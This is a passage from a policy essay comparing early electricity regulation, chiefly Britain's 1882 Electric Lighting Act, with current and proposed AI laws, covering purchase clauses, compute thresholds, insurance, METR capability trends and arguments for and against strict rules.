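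The duties are mostly paperwork, testing and security, so the direct cost should be small next to what these companies spend on computing. This is a guess based on what the laws require, and a bad audit system or a long dispute with a regulator could make it wrong. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as how many staff work on compliance and how many days each finished model waited for legal review.

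## Which lessons carry over to AI rules, and which do not?

Legislatures are slow to fix a bad rule, and companies blame the law for their own failures. Both lessons from electricity carry over well to AI because they depend on how politicians and companies behave, which hasn't changed much since 1882. Purchase clauses and small supply districts are somewhat useful guides to rules for data centres, but poor guides to rules for AI models, which use no streets and soon go out of date.

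### How writers use the comparison

*Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity in military history, calls comparing AI to electricity standard among social scientists, policymakers and AI researchers. In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he saw a future where intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water", according to Sitaraman's *AI as a Public Utility* (2026). Ridyard's newspaper column *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* (2026) replied that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols.

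Several writers conclude that governments should regulate uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. Tom Wheeler, a former head of America's communications regulator, argues this in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, mainly from railways and the telegraph. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) applies the idea to electricity. It imagines a Department of Electricity in 1900 writing one code for everything from houses to toys, and says this would have been hopelessly complex. Separate rules for buildings and toasters worked better. Brian Williamson, a policy consultant, writes for CEPA, a think tank, that regulators of steam and electricity "didn't rush" and waited until they could see particular dangers.

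Governments left most uses of electricity to separate rules, but they regulated supply early and directly. Parliament passed the 1882 Act when hardly anyone in Britain had bought current, and New York's insurers had wiring rules before Pearl Street opened. The Act's most harmful clause was probably the one about who would own the station, so advice to regulate uses would not have helped Parliament avoid it.

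*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) links the same way of thinking to the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by what people use them for. That description fits the high-risk rules well, but the Act's duties on the largest models depend on how much computing went into training them, whatever their use.

Advocates of light regulation mostly take their evidence from industries other than electricity. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, contrasts American cable and satellite companies, "born in regulatory captivity", with computing companies, which were "born free". An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says light regulation is part of the reason seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are American technology firms. Neither discusses electricity, whose history would give their argument mixed support. Tokyo's companies, which started without franchises,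 reached more homes than Berlin's franchised company, but Berlin became one of the world's leading electrical cities.

The Harvard law professor Noah Feldman told a conference that electricity was probably the most regulated industry in American history and was still innovative (Jones, 2024, *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity*). That is a fair reply to the claim that regulation kills an industry, but it doesn't show that electricity grew as fast as it could have. The most direct study of state commissions suggests they led companies to build less plant.

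Some researchers prefer other comparisons. RAND, an American research organisation, examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not electricity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the nuclear comparison, argues that an analogy can usefully show what won't work for AI. Using electricity this way means identifying the feature of the technology that made each lesson true, then checking whether AI has it.

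### Vetoes without a duty to act

A council's refusal mattered because a company needed the town's streets to reach customers, and because the council did not have to supply those customers itself.

Companies need a local council's permission to build data centres but not to release AI models. Because a data centre can serve the same customers from another town, refusals would hold back computing as a whole only if they left few good sites.

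A national licence for AI models would bring back the old problem in a worse form, because a developer could not apply elsewhere, as an electricity company could apply to another town. The obvious remedy is a deadline for the licensing decision. A British provisional order took about a year, while the American government's voluntary review of new models lasts at most 30 days.

New York's experience suggests that a deadline for deciding is not enough. Its subway commissioners had 60 days to find a plan, but years later the city still had too few conduits. The EU's late technical standards caused a similar problem. When companies need a public body's work in order to comply, the law could instead start their duties a fixed time after that work is finished.

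### Ownership terms

The purchase clause deterred investors because a power station stayed in one place, lasted for decades and made its money slowly. An AI model loses much of its commercial value once a better one is available, so a right to buy it after 21 years would cost its owner almost nothing. Data centres are more like power stations, and Latitude Media's *The case for AI as a public utility* makes that comparison, but their chips don't last nearly as long as the buildings.

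A modern version of the clause would have to take effect much sooner to deter investors as much. Suppose a government could take over an AI developer after five years, and investors want a 15 per cent return because the business is risky. A pound due in five years would then be worth about 50p today, the same as a pound due in twelve years at 6 per cent. A five-year term now would therefore deter investors about as much as a twelve-year term in 1882. The Commons first approved a term of fifteen years and soon thought even that too short.

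The price would matter even more for an AI developer. An electricity company bought out at a price that excluded goodwill still received the value of its engines and cables. Investors value an AI developer mostly for its expected earnings, so they would lose nearly everything they had paid for if the price covered only its equipment.

None of the main American bills or the EU's rules contains such a clause, but the question still matters because some people propose treating AI as a public utility. Sitaraman suggests deciding for each layer of the industry whether it needs utility-style rules, and which ones. The layers are usually chips, data centres, models and the products built on them. That is better than what Parliament did in 1882, when it applied the terms it had written for horse tramways to electric light.

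### Boundaries fixed too early

London's small districts suited the technology of the early 1880s but became a serious handicap once large stations were cheaper.

AI companies have no supply districts, but lawmakers still write fixed numbers into AI bills before they know how the technology will develop. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of that much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have fallen below $100 million after about sixteen months. After that, the bill would not have covered a new model trained with that much computation, however dangerous it was. SB 53, which California passed the next year, applies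 most of its duties according to the developer's revenue instead.

A badly chosen threshold is easier to correct than a badly drawn district because legislators can change a number, although they may be slow to do so. London's suppliers had bought engines and laid cables for separate systems, so changing the law would not have been enough to connect them.

Separate state AI laws look more like London's local electricity districts. For now, though, California, New York and Illinois require similar things, so a company can probably use one safety framework in all three, adding an audit for Illinois. The comparison would be much closer if states began to set requirements that no single model could meet, just as neighbouring London stations could not share power because they ran at different frequencies.

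### Rules that take years to amend

British companies had to wait until 1888 for a longer term because the purchase rules were in a statute that only Parliament could change.

The safety rules in the same Act were much easier to change because the Board of Trade wrote them, and the Board let Ferranti go far above its early voltage limits. Companies hardly complained about these rules. That must be partly because the rules cost them less than the purchase terms did, but it probably also helped that an official could adjust them.

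British law on motor vehicles was even slower to change. An Act of 1865 limited road locomotives to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam engines that could weigh 14 tons. It did not raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896, when engineers were already building much lighter cars.

Legislatures are slow to revise laws, and this applies to AI as much as it did to electricity. Even when the EU postponed its high-risk rules, it left most of their content alone. This slowness is a reason to let a regulator set technical details such as thresholds and tests, while the legislature decides who may stop a release and on what grounds. Regulators make mistakes too. For example, Marindin's rule about second companies in London was out of date within a few years.

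### Codes that insurers enforce

Fire insurers could enforce wiring rules by refusing to cover a building, and they had a good reason to get the rules right because they paid when a building burned. An inspector could also check a fuse or a joint by looking at it.

Some harms from AI would suit this arrangement. If a company's chatbot gives customers wrong advice, an insurer could learn from many small claims and charge less to firms that test their systems properly. Disasters are harder to insure because many large claims can arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buildings, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10,000 fire. It expects to pay $1 million a year, and if the fires are independent it will rarely pay more than $1.3 million. Now suppose 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that costs every firm $10,000. The expected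 cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer needs $100 million ready for the year when the flaw appears.

In the worst cases, losses could exceed what any insurer could pay, and a company that might go bankrupt anyway has little reason to buy full cover. There is also no safety test for AI models yet that is as simple as looking at a fuse. So insurers might improve everyday AI products much as they seem to have improved wiring, but they are unlikely to replace public rules on catastrophic risk.

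The Illinois audits are similar in form to the insurers' inspections, but the developer pays the auditor, who loses nothing directly if the model causes harm. An auditor who shared the loss would have more reason to be strict.

### Companies that blame the law, or want one

The crash in electrical shares and the Electric Lighting Act came in the same summer, so failed companies could blame the Act. The same could easily happen with AI. Shackell's *Today's AI hype has echoes of a devastating technology boom and bust* compares AI with the American electrification boom of the 1920s, which ended in the crash of 1929. If AI investment collapsed in the year a new law took effect, many companies would blame the law.

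Companies' complaints about a rule can be right even when they are self-interested. Gordon had an obvious interest in attacking the purchase clause, but his point that electricity companies earned money too slowly for a 21-year term holds up well. Kennedy and Delargy first called the Act's effect trivial but later accepted that it did some harm.

The most useful check in the British case was to compare supply companies, which the clause covered, with equipment makers, which it did not. Researchers could make a similar comparison between AI developers just above and just below a legal threshold, though very few companies are near one. Product delays are easier to study. If a company launches late in Europe and blames the law, researchers could check its rivals' launch dates and the languages its product supports at launch.

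Accidents also give companies a chance to ask for rules that suit them. After the wire deaths of 1889, Edison proposed a voltage limit that would have outlawed most of his competitors. The Cato article warns that large AI companies will support rules for the same reason, and that warning is sound. It also argues that rules based on a model's size favour big firms, but this doesn't fit the current laws, which put most of their duties on the biggest developers.

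### Streets and natural monopoly

Every supply company needed to run wires through a city's streets, so the city could ask for fees, free lamps or eventual ownership in return for access. Governments have less to bargain with over AI models. They have more leverage over data centres and chips, because they can offer or withhold land, grid connections, public contracts and export licences.

Parliament wrote the purchase clause because it feared another monopoly like gas. AI models share part of the cost structure that made gas a monopoly, since training is expensive and each extra user costs little. But a rival AI company doesn't have to lay a second set of cables to every house, and several companies already sell competing models to the same customers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also make it harder for any one company to charge monopoly prices. Nesta, a British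 research foundation, published an essay arguing that these models show there are no unavoidable economies of scale in training, but that goes too far, because somebody still had to pay for the training.

The same essay predicts natural monopolies elsewhere, such as in services that confirm which person an AI agent is acting for. If so, the old arguments about price control and public ownership apply to those monopolies and give little support for similar terms on the models themselves.

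### Harms that spread, and mistakes that last

A live wire could kill the person who touched it, and a bad installation could burn down a building or a street, but neither endangered the next city. New York could therefore make mistakes while other places watched, and each town could choose its own rules.

Some AI harms are local in the same way, such as bad medical advice to one user. But a model that is good at hacking can attack computers in any country, so a state with strict rules gets little protection if the next state has none. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) accepted the comparison with electricity but added that AI systems take actions of their own, which are partly unpredictable. Electric current did not pursue goals, and its dangers were mostly local. These differences are a good reason for national or international rules on the most capable models, and they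 weaken the case for local experiments that the history of electricity seems to support.

New York could also undo a mistake. Gilroy's men cut down the dangerous wires, and the lamps later came back. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can likewise withdraw it, as Anthropic did within days in June 2026. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can collect all the copies. A rule on publishing weights therefore has to work before release, while a rule on models that stay with their developers can rely partly on fixing problems afterwards.

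Bad rules can also last a long time. Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* describes how America's arrangements for electricity outlived the conditions that produced them. Britain's small electricity undertakings survived until nationalisation in 1948.

### Pace

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The table applies that rate to delays of different lengths and, for comparison, includes the growth of British electricity use per person between 1895 and 1915, about 22 per cent a year.

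| Delay | Growth in AI task length | Growth in British electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (American voluntary review) | 1.2 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 year (a provisional order) | 10 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 years (likely upper range of the Act's delay) | 100 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 years (from the 1882 Act to its amendment) | 1,000,000 times | 3.3 times |

The two columns measure different things, ability and use, and the last AI figure should not be taken literally. But the figure does show that a law written for today's models could be badly out of date before a legislature amended it.

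The doubling time seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the same tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The task lengths, however, could be off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

It is harder to say whether the trend applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolated task lengths are 33 and 41 times too long at an 80 per cent success rate. METR's update also included tasks that need judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

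*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) treats AI as a general technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without being a new kind of being. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades. Electricity supports this view, since most British homes still had none in 1920. The forecast can be right even if METR's trend in what models can do continues, because it is about how fast people change their work. If both hold, rules on how hospitals or banks use AI have time to develop, as wiring codes did, but rules on developers have much less time.

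AI may also speed up its own development in a way power stations did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research.

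### Replies from both sides

People who want stricter AI rules can accept all the evidence on electricity and still argue that it concerns a smaller kind of risk. The 1882 Act probably delayed electrification in Britain by two years or less, and the towns eventually got electric light. A disaster that killed millions of people could not be undone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI needs governance urgently, and Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* lists human extinction among the risks of the present hands-off approach.

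Their argument has a simple form. Suppose a rule delays the benefits of AI by *d* years and lowers the chance of a disaster by *p*, and the disaster would be as bad as losing *L* years of those benefits. The rule is worth having if

*p* × *L* > *d*

If the disaster would be as bad as losing a century of benefits, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than two percentage points. For a 30-day delay, a cut of a tenth of a point is enough. The history of electricity gives some idea of the delay, *d*, that different kinds of rules cause, and the delays from safety rules were not especially long. It gives no evidence about the reduction in risk, *p*.

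People who want fewer rules can point to the 1882 Act, which looked reasonable but probably still held back construction. Parliament had consulted the companies and tripled the term before passing it. Edison's voltage limit could have done lasting damage too. If well-informed people got electricity this wrong, legislators may do worse with AI, which changes faster. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, that safety laws written now to prevent catastrophe would aim at the wrong targets. The Cato article adds that delay can also harm people if it holds back medical tools or self-driving cars.

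This is a good argument against detailed rules that are hard to change, but a weaker one for waiting. New York could learn from the accident that killed Feeks because it killed only one man, happened in public, and had a clear cause. The city then had time to fix its wires. Waiting for accidents before writing rules makes sense only if the first serious ones are small enough to learn from, and nobody knows whether that will be true of AI.
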